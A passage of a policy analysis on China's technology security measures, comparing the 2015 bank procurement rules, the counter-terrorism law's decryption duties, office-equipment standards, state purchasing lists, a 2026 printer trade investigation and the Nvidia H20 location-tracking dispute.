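In early 2015 the United States objected to two Chinese measures. One set quotas for "secure and controllable" technology in banks. The other, a draft counter-terrorism law, would have required internet companies to build in police access to encrypted communications. Four US cabinet members wrote to their Chinese counterparts about both, according to an unnamed American official in DW's *China defends surveillance* (2015). China suspended the bank rules that April. It passed the law in December after removing several clauses that foreigners disliked, but still required companies to help the police with decryption. Both measures faced much the same foreign pressure in the same months, so comparing them gives better evidence of China's motives than looking at either alone.

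### What the banks had to buy

On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) issued a circular together with the state planning commission and the ministries of science and industry. It told banks to make at least 75% of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019, according to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015). From 2015 each bank had to raise its share by at least 15% a year and spend at least 5% of its technology budget on research into such technology. The 15% presumably means percentage points, since five annual rises of 15 points would take a bank from zero to 75%, while five years of 15% growth would take a bank from 10% to only about 20%.

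The CBRC and the industry ministry followed with guidelines on 26 December, which sorted products into 10 categories and 68 subcategories and set conditions for each. *China Banking IT regulation tightened up* (2015), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, highlights the most notable conditions. For certain products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property, and the supplier had to file its source code with the CBRC. Suppliers generally had to set up research and service centres in China. Some products had to use Chinese encryption, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016).

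According to Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at the same firm, the CBRC guidelines defined "secure and controllable" partly by the risk that a broken supply channel or an intellectual property restriction would stop repairs and upgrades. Chinese regulators were therefore planning for a cut-off more than three years before the American ban on ZTE. The ownership condition has a better security rationale here than in the MLPS, because a bank may be unable to maintain software if its foreign owner withdraws the licence. Having source code on file would also help with maintenance, and it would let inspectors look for backdoors if they could confirm that the bank's programs were built from that code.

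Other features of the rules had more to do with commerce. The CBRC listed lower costs among its objectives, and foreign servers were an obvious target. Servers sold in China for an average of 2.4 times their American price, according to an analysis that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites. The timing of the rules fits the industrial-policy explanation, because a Chinese alternative was already on sale: China had launched its first home-made high-end server, the Tiansuo K1, in January 2013. But it also fits the security explanation, because the rules followed the Snowden disclosures.

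The CBRC wanted banks to start with network equipment, storage and smaller servers, and to leave mainframes and databases until later. Chinese suppliers were weakest in mainframes and databases, as they had been in processors for "trusted" PCs, so we can infer little about the motive from this sequence.

Schaub (2015), another King & Wood Mallesons lawyer, thought the rules were largely about national security and that the PRISM disclosures had helped trigger them. He thought the government probably also wanted to build up Chinese technology firms. He reported that foreign suppliers seemed to have received far fewer orders from Chinese banks in 2014. If so, banks were already changing suppliers before the detailed guidelines existed.

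State access explains little about these rules. The authorities did not need an American company's source code to obtain records from state-owned Chinese banks. The code might have helped Chinese intelligence agencies find flaws to exploit in foreign banks that ran the same software, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that suppliers' customers abroad would worry about this. But that would be a motive for spying on other countries rather than for keeping systems in China open to the police.

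### The retreat of April 2015

The CBRC began to relax its requirements before the formal American complaints. According to KPMG's summary of a clarification the CBRC issued on 12 February, source-code filing became negotiable. Software firms could submit certificates for their intellectual property instead of sharing it, and banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality. A foreign company could qualify by sharing its core know-how or developing technology jointly with Chinese partners.

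The CBRC loosened both the source-code inspection and its other requirements, but it still wanted know-how from foreign firms. A regulator that mainly feared backdoors should have kept the inspection and dropped the rest. Industrial policy explains the CBRC's choice well, but so does fear of being cut off by suppliers, since a bank that understands its own systems can keep them running after the supplier leaves.

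On 26 March the United States turned to trade law and raised the rules in a WTO committee on investment measures. It argued that they discriminated against foreign products, amounted to a local-content requirement, and broke the promise China made when it joined the WTO that state-owned companies would buy on commercial grounds. It did not dispute China's right to improve cybersecurity, according to NCCU (2015), a trade-law bulletin from a university in Taiwan. In April the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, met Premier Li Keqiang, and the suspension followed soon after, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017).

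The suspension notice was dated 13 April. Three days later Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at the CAC, explained it to foreign trade associations. One of them, USITO, published his remarks in *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. Zhao said that parts of the guidelines were out of line with China's national principles and positions, but that the government would still require the CBRC to improve security in banking. The CAC was the secretariat of the cybersecurity group that Xi chaired. Its role in explaining the bank regulator's suspension supports the view that the new group could overrule individual agencies, and in this case it did so in the foreigners' favour.

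Chinese banks also had reason to object, because many relied on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage that would have been expensive and risky to replace. The notice cited proposals from "financial institutions in the banking industry and related parties", according to a Reuters story that l33tdawg (2015) reposted as *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*. The authorities may have preferred to credit Chinese banks rather than admit that they had yielded to Washington, so the notice does not show which pressure mattered more.

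### Where the phrase went next

At talks in June 2015, China promised to withdraw the guidelines and seek public comment on a new draft. Before Xi's state visit to Washington that September, CBRC officials called in companies including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft to discuss bringing the rules back, according to Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*.

In October the insurance regulator published a draft that also required "secure and controllable" technology. After more foreign objections, it notified the WTO of a revised draft in April 2016. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that the revision no longer mentioned Chinese intellectual property, Chinese research or Chinese-developed encryption, but still applied the MLPS and required certification by Chinese bodies. Removing those references conceded less than it appeared to, because the intellectual-property condition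 in the MLPS would still have applied when an insurer with a grade-three system bought a firewall.

The phrase "secure and controllable" spread well beyond finance. In September 2015 China's cabinet published a plan for big data that set 2020 as the date for critical departments to adopt "secure and controllable" products, according to USTR (2015). Regulators used the phrase in rules on telecoms, credit reporting, online commerce and health care. In February 2017 the CAC made security and controllability the basic criteria in its draft rules for reviewing network products.

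China promised not to use the phrase as a trade barrier. In 2016 it agreed that its cybersecurity measures for commercial technology should be narrow and non-discriminatory, and should not "unnecessarily" impose nationality-based conditions on companies' purchases, according to the US Trade Representative's *2016 China Report to Congress* (2016). The word "unnecessarily" left Chinese regulators to decide which conditions were necessary.

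### The draft law and the final text

The counter-terrorism law came from a different part of the government. The national counter-terrorism body led the drafting from April 2014, with the Ministry of Public Security taking part. When the legislative official Lang Sheng presented the official explanation of the draft that October, he cited frequent violent attacks as the reason for the law. Such attacks had taken place, and *The implications of China's draft anti-terrorism law for global technology*, published by the privacy association IAPP, mentions mass stabbings at railway stations in Kunming and Urumqi and a jeep driven into pedestrians at Tiananmen Square.

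| Subject | Draft of late 2014 | Law of December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Police access | Telecoms and internet companies had to build technical interfaces into their services from the design stage | Companies must provide technical interfaces to the police and state security agencies to prevent or investigate terrorism |
| Encryption | Companies had to submit their encryption schemes for examination and file them with the police | Companies must help with decryption, with no filing in advance |
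| Location of data | Companies had to keep their servers and Chinese users' data in China | No such requirement |
| Terrorist content | Companies had to monitor for it, stop it and report it | Largely the same duty |

The draft did not require the police to notify anyone before using the interfaces or to show that the data was connected with terrorism, according to ChinaFile's *Will China’s New Anti-Terrorism Law Mean the End of Privacy?*. In early March 2015 President Obama said he had raised the draft with Xi and that China would have to change it if it wanted to do business with the United States, as The Star's *Obama sharply criticizes China's plans for new technology rules* (2015) reported. Later that month the legislature postponed the third reading, according to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015). The legislature passed the law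 on 27 December by 158 votes to none, with one abstention.

Observers disagreed about how much China had given up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the legal site Mondaq, in *China passes counter terrorism law*, took the final text to mean that companies must hand over encryption keys. Bissell (2015), in *What China's Anti-Terrorism Legislation Actually Says*, translated the duty from the Chinese text as providing "technical interfaces, decryption, and other technical assistance". He considered this a retreat from the draft but thought it unclear what decryption would involve. On his reading, a company that holds a key could comply by decrypting a suspect's messages itself and keeping the key, though the police could still press the company to give it up.

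A more important change concerns services whose operators hold no keys. A messaging company can decrypt a message for the police if it stores its users' keys on its own server, but not if it uses end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys only on the users' phones. Under the draft, a company using end-to-end encryption might have had to redesign its service before launching it. The final law does not clearly require that. Adam Segal nevertheless predicted, in an interview with Geller in *U.S. companies should worry about Beijing’s new anti-terrorism law*, that Apple and the Chinese government were heading towards a confrontation over end-to-end encryption.

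Foreigners welcomed the removal of the requirement to store data in China from the counter-terrorism law, but China had already moved part of that demand to another bill. In July 2015, five months before the final vote on the counter-terrorism law, the legislature had published a draft Cybersecurity Law that required operators of critical information infrastructure to keep personal and important business data in the country. This covered fewer companies than the counter-terrorism draft had.

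### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials did not deny that they wanted access. Fu Ying, the legislature's spokeswoman, said that many Western governments, including Washington, had also asked companies for encryption keys, and that Chinese companies in the United States had long faced strict security checks. Fortune's *China tells U.S. tech* (2015), a Reuters story, quotes her promising to listen to other views while ensuring that the law served China's counter-terrorism interests. The National Law Review's *China's controversial new antiterrorism law raises concerns* reports that Hong Lei, a foreign ministry spokesman, later said the drafters had modelled the law on American and European legislation.

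This argument has some merit. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires telecoms carriers to build their networks so that the police can intercept calls, which is similar to the "technical interfaces" requirement in the Chinese draft. Theodore Moran, a professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that there was "all kinds of hypocrisy" in the American complaints, and that American authorities could also pursue data stored in other countries.

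But CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. American police also generally need a court order to intercept communications, although in intelligence cases the court may sit in secret. The Chinese draft required companies to submit their encryption for examination before any investigation. The final law is closer to Western practice than the draft was, but Chinese companies have no independent court where they can contest a demand. Fu's comparison is therefore a fair defence of lawful access in general but a much weaker one of the original draft.

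She and Hong openly defended police access as a legitimate purpose of the law, so there is little doubt that access was one of the government's motives.

### Whether the police need a root of trust

The state-access explanation fits the counter-terrorism law well, but that law concerns services, and a root of trust is a component. State access would explain the demand for Chinese chips only if the authorities could gain something from the chip that they could not get more easily from a company.

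Domestic hardware gives the Chinese authorities almost no additional access to data on a company's servers. The counter-terrorism law already obliges telecoms and internet companies to help them, and the Cybersecurity Law obliges internet companies to hand over data on request. According to Laskai and Segal, a draft data law of 2020 reinforced that duty. These obligations are the same whether a company's servers use American or Chinese chips, and they also apply to foreign companies that operate in China. Segal told Geller that the 2015 law mostly made existing surveillance practices legal, which suggests that the police already had much of this access while foreign hardware still dominated Chinese networks.

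The state-access explanation is stronger for locked devices. Police who seize a laptop may find that a TPM or TCM protects the key to its disk. If the owner refuses to unlock it, the police need a weakness in the chip or help from its maker. The counter-terrorism law's decryption duty applies to telecoms operators and internet service providers, which would not normally include a chipmaker. But a Chinese maker that depends on the State Cryptographic Administration for its product certificate would find an informal request hard to refuse, while an American maker could refuse more easily. A Chinese chip therefore gives the police an advantage, but only for one device at a time and only after they have seized it.

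Control of the chip could also help the authorities keep an encrypted messenger off a phone, but regulators can already block the messenger's servers or order app stores to remove it, and both methods work on phones with foreign chips. A copied attestation key would be even less useful, because it can't decrypt anything.

### The evidence for escrowed keys and weak algorithms

Laskai and Segal make a much stronger claim in their 2021 update. They write that Beijing requires commercial companies to maintain backdoors or "key escrows", in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key, but they cite no source. They document no case of an escrowed TCM key and identify no deliberate weakness in SM2, SM3 or SM4. In 2015 Segal had told Geller that any agreements between the Chinese state and its own companies were not public. Escrow of TCM keys is therefore an inference from how China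 treats other keys, with no public evidence for it in their work.

The history of the counter-terrorism law also makes a general key escrow rule less likely, at least for that period. If every company already had to deposit its keys, the drafters would have had little reason to require companies to file their encryption schemes with the police, a requirement they later dropped. A secret or informal escrow practice could still have existed alongside the public law, and an agency that relied on one would have cared less about the filing requirement being dropped.

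Deliberately weakening its algorithms would be riskier for China than escrow. Its 2019 encryption law reserves two of three classes of encryption for state secrets, so officials could weaken the commercial class, which includes the SM algorithms, without exposing classified files. But Chinese banks and power companies also rely on commercial encryption. A foreign agency that discovered the weakness could read their data or forge their signatures, and China would have to replace the algorithm everywhere to repair the damage.

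Escrow avoids that problem because an outsider can't discover a stored key by studying the published mathematics. But whoever steals the store of keys can use all of them, as the theft from Gemalto showed.

Better evidence could be a leaked instruction ordering TCM makers to deposit keys with a state body, a finding that the keys in a batch of chips were predictable, or court records showing that the police had opened TCM-protected disks without the owner's password. Until such evidence appears, a foreign government evaluating a Chinese chip can reasonably treat escrow as a risk, but it has much less basis for treating escrow as the reason China wanted the chip.

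### Political control and commercial development

Laskai and Segal describe Chinese encryption policy as a contest between political control and commercial development. They argue that the state discouraged companies from adopting encryption by insisting on access, held back the Chinese encryption industry by insisting on "secure and controllable" products, and left Chinese data less secure through both policies. Some officials concluded that too much regulation had made companies neglect encryption as a basic precaution.

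The government also had new commercial reasons to want good encryption. It hoped to lead in blockchain technology, which depends on cryptography, and to make Chinese digital products more trustworthy to foreign buyers. Chinese users had grown more worried about personal data leaks. IAPP had warned in 2015 that Chinese internet companies could lose customers abroad if foreigners believed Beijing could read their data.

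China responded by encouraging encryption while preserving the state's access to data. By 2021 officials seemed ready to make companies encrypt financial transactions, biometric data, location histories and other sensitive information. Laskai and Segal point out that the government also collects such data for surveillance. Encryption protects the data from criminals and foreign spies, but companies must still hand it over to the state. Laskai and Segal doubt that foreign companies will be eager to cooperate on those terms.

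Their account explains why the state might accept strong algorithms and even foreign products. If a company can decrypt its own data and must do so on request, the police can still get that data when the company uses a strong cipher. They lose access when only the user holds the key. On this reading, if China's motive is state access, it should hold firm on who can be compelled to decrypt and be fairly flexible about which country the chip comes from.

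### Why the concessions differed

China suspended the bank guidelines entirely but kept their aim, which soon reappeared in other rules. It enacted the counter-terrorism law on its own timetable, but dropped the requirements for built-in interfaces and the filing of encryption schemes. Foreign companies won a faster and more visible concession on the bank rules, but arguably a more lasting one on the law.

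The burden on Chinese organisations explains part of the difference. Banks faced years of replacing systems that worked, and they could raise this with the regulator. Chinese internet companies already cooperated with the police, so the law required little more of them. Foreign companies had more to lose because, as Segal told Geller, helping the Chinese police with decryption would make it harder to refuse the US government the same help.

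The bank rules were also easier to attack under trade law. They were designed to favour Chinese products, and American officials could cite four WTO agreements against them. The officials cited only the agreement on technical barriers to trade against the draft counter-terrorism law, according to Akin Gump. The law imposed the same duties on Chinese and foreign companies, so it was hard to call protectionist, even if foreign companies found it harder to comply.

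The clauses that China dropped from the law were the ones the police needed least. If a company holds its users' keys, the police can get the users' data through an interface built in advance or one supplied on request, though the first is more convenient. A built-in interface would have mattered much more for end-to-end encrypted services, where the company does not hold the keys. China dropped the requirement from this law anyway, which suggests either that foreign pressure had a real effect or that officials expected to deal with such services by other means, such as blocking them.

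China justified both measures by security and changed both, which doesn't fit the ECIPE claim that security demands are not negotiable. The outcomes fit better with the idea that each motive makes China unwilling to compromise on one thing. In the counter-terrorism law, that was the ability to compel decryption, which China kept while giving up the details. The motive behind the bank rules is harder to identify. Their suspension would be expected if the motive was industrial policy, since the rules hurt influential Chinese firms, but a regulator afraid of losing American suppliers would also have hesitated to drive them out before it had replacements.

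## Printers and government purchasing, 2022 to 2026

The clearest recent attempt to make the TCM compulsory was a proposed rule for office printers and copiers. Chinese standards bodies proposed it in 2022, foreign manufacturers objected, and the final 2024 standard made the TCM optional. Over the same years, the Chinese government tightened the rules on what its own offices and state-owned companies may buy, and foreign objections had much less effect on those rules.

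### The draft of 2022

A modern office copier is a networked computer, often with a disk that keeps copies of documents, so a government has good reason to worry about its software. On 16 April 2022, three state technical bodies and three Chinese makers of office equipment proposed a new security standard to TC260. According to SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards on behalf of European standards organisations, they considered the existing standards, from 2012 and 2020, out of date. Those standards did not address risks in the supply chain, hardware, application software or data security.

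Foreign manufacturers objected mainly to three clauses. One required suppliers to design, develop, produce and maintain their devices in China and to use key components designed and made there. This requirement would have shut foreign suppliers out of government purchasing. Another allowed outside technology only if it had no record of supply interruptions for political, diplomatic or trade reasons. The third made the TCM compulsory by requiring compliance with its national specification, GB/T 29829.

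The key components included the main control chip and the laser scanner, but also capacitors, resistors and motors. A control chip could copy a document and send it elsewhere, but a motor couldn't, so fear of espionage doesn't explain why the motor had to be Chinese. A wish to protect Chinese component makers would explain it, and so would fear of losing foreign supplies, because factories can't build copiers without motors.

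The clause on interruptions suggests that fear of a cut-off was at least part of the motive. The sponsors submitted their proposal seven weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and soon after HP and other Western technology companies stopped shipping to Russia. A later version of the clause required that supplies of outside technology not stop for political or diplomatic reasons. No foreign company could honestly promise that, since its own government might order it to stop.

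Chinese customers bought an estimated 900,000 to 1 million multifunction copiers a year, about 40% more than Japanese customers did, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China targets foreign tech manufacturers with national standards plan* (2022). Government offices accounted for about 30% of these purchases. Government offices, infrastructure operators and other priority fields, such as education and medicine, together accounted for more than half. The draft also covered operators of critical information infrastructure, and the article reported that China might later extend the standards to personal computers and servers.

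Japanese suppliers worried about their designs as well as their sales. An official at Japan's trade ministry told the outlet that information could leak if the Chinese side learned about "backdoors and other features that are inserted at the design and development stage". The remark supports the Chinese premise that the designer of a networked copier may know ways into it that the buyer does not, though it doesn't establish that Japanese copiers contain backdoors.

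China's armed forces apparently used such machines too. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan’s office device manufacturers paying heavy price 20 years in making* (2022) describes copiers in Chinese military offices, painted olive drab with a red star, that looked Chinese but had apparently been designed and made with a Japanese company's help. A rule based only on brand would have allowed these machines, but the 2022 draft would have caught them because it covered who designed the device and where the parts came from. That part of the draft therefore had a real security purpose, even if the part about motors did not.

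### How the TCM became optional

According to SESEC, TC260 approved the project with the disputed clauses still in the draft. The committee then revised the text over two years of discussion with manufacturers. It published a draft for comment on 25 August 2023, and the government issued the final standard, GB/T 29244-2024, on 29 September 2024.

| Subject | First draft, 2022 | Draft for comment, August 2023 | Final standard, September 2024 |
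|---|---|---|---|
| Design and production in China | Compulsory, including key components | Removed | Removed |
| Political interruptions of supply | Outside technology needed a clean record | Removed | Removed |
| TCM | Compulsory | Removed from the firmware clause, though foreign firms feared it might return | Optional |
| Devices covered | Those for government and critical infrastructure | All office devices | All office devices |

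The dispute over the TCM was the last of the three to end. SESEC reported in 2023 that foreign suppliers said replacing the TPM with a TCM in medium- and high-security devices would cost too much. It gave no figure, and the suppliers had an interest in making the cost sound high. But the objection is plausible, because a separate chip for one country means another circuit board, different firmware and more testing. China could have reduced the cost by accepting a TPM 2.0 with the SM algorithms, which would have met a demand for Chinese algorithms but not for a Chinese chip.

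SESEC's *China Releases National Recommended Standard on Security of Office Devices* concludes that manufacturers can apply the final text without facing technical barriers to trade. This conclusion carries some weight because SESEC had urged European companies to oppose the first draft. The standard's published front matter supports SESEC's account of how the text changed. At least eight of the 28 organisations that drafted the standard were foreign-owned, including HP, Canon, Epson and Brother, according to *GB/T 29244-2024 English PDF*, a standards dealer's machine translation. A decade earlier, an American trade group had described TC260, the Chinese committee responsible for the standard, as closed to foreigners.

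The committee dropped the requirement for a Chinese module but still required devices to protect their firmware, which the TCM was supposed to do. The front matter lists new firmware security requirements, with matching tests, among the main changes from the older standards. If officials had believed that only a Chinese root of trust could protect a copier, they would have had reason to insist on the TCM and concede something else. The outcome fits industrial policy better, since China retreated when the rule would have burdened companies that supply much of its market. It also fits a moderate version of the security explanation, in which officials prefer a Chinese chip but will accept a foreign one in a low-risk device.

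The concession may also be smaller than it looks. The standard, in force since 1 April 2025, is recommended, and it still lists the TCM specification among the documents needed to apply it. Foreign manufacturers have won the right to sell copiers with a TPM, but Chinese government offices don't have to buy them. The standard also covers procurement, so a ministry could require the optional module in a tender.

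A more important test is the revision of China's recommended standard for trusted computing on servers, which dates from 2018. TC260 announced the revision on 15 July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a database entry on digital regulation, still listed it as under deliberation in June 2026. A server is far more likely than a copier to hold a bank's records or run an AI model, and China has a stronger server industry than it had when it wrote the first TCM specification. If the revision makes the TCM compulsory even after foreign suppliers object, the printer case will look like an exception for unimportant equipment, but if it accepts either the TPM or the TCM, the compromise will look more general.

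### Orders to state companies

The state can also create demand for Chinese technology by telling its own organisations what to buy. In March 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a September 2022 directive, known as Document 79, told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their computer systems by 2027. The newspaper reported that the order was so sensitive that officials and executives could read it but not copy it.

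*A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (Jin, 2025), a report from a Washington think tank, describes the same directive more broadly, with the 2027 deadline covering dependence on all Western information and communications technology. The difference in scope matters for roots of trust because a company could replace an American database with a Chinese one and leave an American TPM in the server. The newspaper's description covers only software, so Document 79 is better evidence of a general drive for Chinese suppliers than of a demand for Chinese chips.

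The directive came a month before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so those restrictions cannot have caused it, though earlier American measures against ZTE and Huawei could have. A deadline that covers the software of whole companies also fits industrial policy, because it guarantees Chinese vendors a market for products that buyers might otherwise consider unready. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) finds that established industries are the first customers for many new Chinese technologies and so shape how those technologies develop. It also finds that Chinese planners give priority to "chokepoint" technologies, which geopolitical rivals control and for which China has no good substitute. Buying Chinese software can therefore both support domestic vendors and reduce dependence on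 those rivals.

Keeping the order secret also makes it harder to challenge. The United States objected to the 2015 bank rules by citing China's WTO promise on purchases by state-owned companies, but a foreign government would find it hard to make the same complaint about a document it cannot obtain. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how strictly the authorities are enforcing the deadline, now about a year away, or which systems they have exempted.

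### The approved lists

The lists of approved processors and operating systems are more public. On 26 December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body, published the first products it rated "safe and reliable". The finance and industry ministries issued new purchasing standards for computers the same day. Under these standards, government offices above the township level had to require approved processors and operating systems, according to a March 2024 *Financial Times* report. The first list had 18 processors, all from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, and none from Intel or AMD. It also excluded Windows, as the approved operating systems were all Chinese products based on Linux. The centre has since added more products.

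According to its guide, the centre assesses both the product and its developer on core technology, security assurance and the capacity for continued development. The *Financial Times* reported that applicants had to submit their complete research documentation and code, and that the main criterion was how much of the design, development and production took place in China. An inspector could find vulnerabilities in the code, so the process has some value against espionage. But a Chinese processor with an undiscovered flaw could do better on the main criterion than an American one with no known flaw. The lists mainly test whether China could keep making and repairing a product without foreign help.

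The criteria alone don't show whether the aim is security against a cut-off or building up Chinese chipmakers. The approved products give better evidence. Processors derived from licensed foreign designs, such as Hygon's chips based on AMD technology, have passed when a Chinese firm controls them. This points to industrial policy more than fear of espionage, because a backdoor in the original design could survive the change of owner. However, the new owner would be better placed to maintain the chip if AMD withdrew.

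Leaving out Intel and AMD also affects roots of trust, because an office that can no longer buy their processors loses the TPMs built into them. The Chinese government can therefore remove these TPMs without any rule that mentions them. While the office-equipment committee spent two years arguing over one chip in a copier, the purchasing standards removed the most common American versions of that chip's function from new government computers.

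Regulators had considered grading products this way long before. In 2016 TC260 drafted standards for scoring how "controllable" a processor, operating system or office suite was. Foreign companies asked in the European Chamber's *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016) what these recommended standards would become. They had reason to ask, because a voluntary score becomes nearly compulsory once the largest customer relies on it.

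Foreign governments have found the purchasing lists hard to contest. METI's *China*, a chapter of the Japanese trade ministry's report on whether Japan's trading partners comply with trade agreements, cites a list of "secure and controllable" products for government purchasing as an example of unclear rules. It also records that, after foreign objections, China added a provision to its Encryption Law that bans requirements to disclose source code. Companies must still hand over their code to get on the approved processor list, but as a condition of selling to the state. This requirement is weak evidence for the state-access explanation, because most applicants are Chinese companies and the processors go into the government's own machines.

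### The price preference

China's newest purchasing rule is milder and applies to far more products. In a notice of 30 September 2025 the State Council's General Office gave domestic products a 20% price advantage in government tenders from 1 January 2026. When domestic and foreign products compete, the buyer reduces the domestic bid by a fifth before comparing prices:

evaluated price = 0.8 × domestic bid

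If a ministry receives bids of 10,000 yuan for an imported copier and 12,000 yuan for a Chinese-made one, it compares them as if the Chinese-made copier cost 20% less, or 9,600 yuan. The Chinese-made copier therefore wins on price, and the ministry pays the full 12,000 yuan. A domestic bid beats a foreign one on price as long as it is less than 1.25 times as high, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

The rule defines "domestic" by place of manufacture, regardless of who owns the factory. A Canon copier built in China can therefore qualify, while a Chinese company's copier built in Vietnam cannot. The finance ministry has five years to set a minimum share of Chinese components for each product, and it can add requirements about key parts and processes for some products. Until it does, production in China is enough. METI notes that the Foreign Investment Law of 2019 already guaranteed equal treatment in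 government purchasing for goods that foreign-owned companies make in China, and the price preference is consistent with that guarantee.

The preference does almost nothing to prevent espionage, because a factory in Suzhou can install Japanese firmware as easily as one in Osaka, and the discount requires no inspection. The preference brings jobs and component orders to China, as industrial policy would aim to do, though local production also gives some protection against a blockade or an export ban.

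The five rules test for quite different things. The last column is an inference from their terms.

| Rule | Main test | Could a foreign-owned company pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Office-equipment draft, 2022 | Design, parts and production in China, plus a TCM | Only by moving its design work and supply chain to China |
| Office-equipment standard, 2024 | Security functions | Yes |
| Document 79 | Whether the software is foreign | Probably not |
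| Approved processors and operating systems | Design, development and production in China | Very unlikely |
| Price preference, 2026 | Production in China | Yes, with a Chinese factory |

None of these tests directly checks who holds a device's keys. The state-access explanation predicts that the authorities would care most about the keys, so the purchasing rules give it little support.

### The printer investigation of August 2026

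Printers returned to the dispute on 5 August 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used trade law to open an investigation into whether imported office equipment with foreign system software harms national security. MOFCOM said it was China's first foreign-trade national security investigation. The investigators have 12 months, which they may extend in special circumstances.

The ministry defines foreign software broadly, including drivers and embedded software that foreign people or companies developed, tested or maintained, according to Xinhua's *China launches national security probe into imported office equipment featuring foreign software* (2026). Software written entirely by a Chinese programmer would still count as foreign if a Japanese company tested it. This breadth has a security rationale, because a hostile firmware update can do harm. China Tech Bite, a newsletter, similarly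 says that printer drivers and firmware provide channels for sending data and controlling the device remotely. All such software has this capability, though, and the newsletter does not show that any supplier has misused it.

But the investigation covers only imports, so it excludes copiers that a Japanese company assembles in China with the same firmware. The limits of the ministry's legal powers might explain this exclusion, which fear of the firmware can't. The ministry is acting under the Foreign Trade Law, and another agency would have to deal with domestic production.

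The investigators will examine how imports affect national security and Chinese manufacturers, and whether those manufacturers can meet demand. The questions about manufacturers are weak evidence of protectionism, because American investigations under Section 232, the US law on imports and national security, also consider the health of domestic industry. A government that fears being cut off from imports also needs to know whether its own factories could replace them.

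The date of the printer investigation suggests that Beijing may also have wanted something to bargain with, a motive that none of the three explanations covers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on the same day China barred six American entities from dealing with organisations in China and tightened controls on drone exports. Xinhua's *Experts say China's first national security investigation in foreign trade marks governance* (2026) counts the investigation among China's countermeasures against American restrictions. If Beijing did want a bargaining chip, it could drop the case in exchange for an American concession even if the security concern were real.

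It had not visibly done so by November. China then extended the suspension of several measures against the United States for two months, including tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American entities. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) does not list the printer investigation among them. The ministry has until August 2027 to finish, and the result will be better evidence of its motive than the announcement was. If it accepts foreign firmware after inspection, or after a Chinese body takes over the signing of updates, security would be the more likely motive. A simple import quota would suggest industrial policy.

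### Why standards soften and purchasing rules harden

Foreign companies could influence the office-equipment standard because they helped draft it. They could see the clauses, calculate what each would cost and propose different wording. The committee also needed a standard that the industry would use, and foreign companies supplied much of the equipment. No foreign supplier had a comparable role when officials wrote Document 79 or when the testing centre decided which processors to approve.

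Trade law also treats technical standards and government purchasing differently. WTO rules discourage technical standards that restrict trade more than necessary, and members regularly question one another's drafts in committee. Government purchasing mostly falls outside those rules unless a country has joined a separate WTO agreement on procurement, which China has not. American officials could therefore cite a treaty if China required a TCM in every copier, but they can do little more than complain if the Chinese finance ministry buys Huawei processors for its own staff, especially since Washington excludes Huawei from its own purchases.

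A compulsory standard for every office device would also have raised prices for private companies across China, including many with no secrets to protect. When a ministry buys a slower Chinese computer, the burden falls on the state, which can decide that the security or industrial benefit is worth it. A strict purchasing rule is easier to defend on security grounds, as the narrowed certification scheme of 2009 was. It also helps industrial policy, because the state can promise Chinese suppliers a large market without persuading private customers.

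Even within purchasing, rules made openly seem to be milder. The price preference, which the finance ministry released for public comment in December 2024, lets foreign-owned factories qualify. Document 79, which the government never published, is reportedly meant to remove foreign software altogether. Three or four rules are too few to show that publicity caused the difference, and officials may have kept Document 79 secret because they had already decided it would be severe.

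A foreign negotiator who wins a change to a Chinese standard should therefore find out whether state buyers will follow it. Officials can leave a foreign product legal and still discourage buyers through an unpublished order or a private warning, as they did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2025.

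## Nvidia's H20 chip and the dispute over location tracking, 2025 to 2026

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, which the company had designed for sale in China. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for exported AI chips to report their location, which lawmakers wanted in order to catch smugglers. China was therefore objecting to a compliance check, which makes this case the closest precedent for a dispute over verifying an AI agreement.

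### How a chip can prove where it is

Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through third countries. Location verification would help regulators find out where the chips end up. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

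One method uses a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key stored inside it, and the landmark times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and a licensed data centre is 300 km away in Johor. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km from the landmark. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, its reply will take at least 25 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear to be in Johor unless someone has copied its key into a machine near the landmark.

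Like attestation, the test relies on the chip's maker for the key and the firmware. Whoever runs the landmark learns which chip replied and roughly where it is, but not what it is computing. A foreign government that collected replies from every American chip in China could still map much of the country's AI capacity. The test can't switch a chip off, though a firmware update could add a shutdown command.

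### What the Chip Security Act would require

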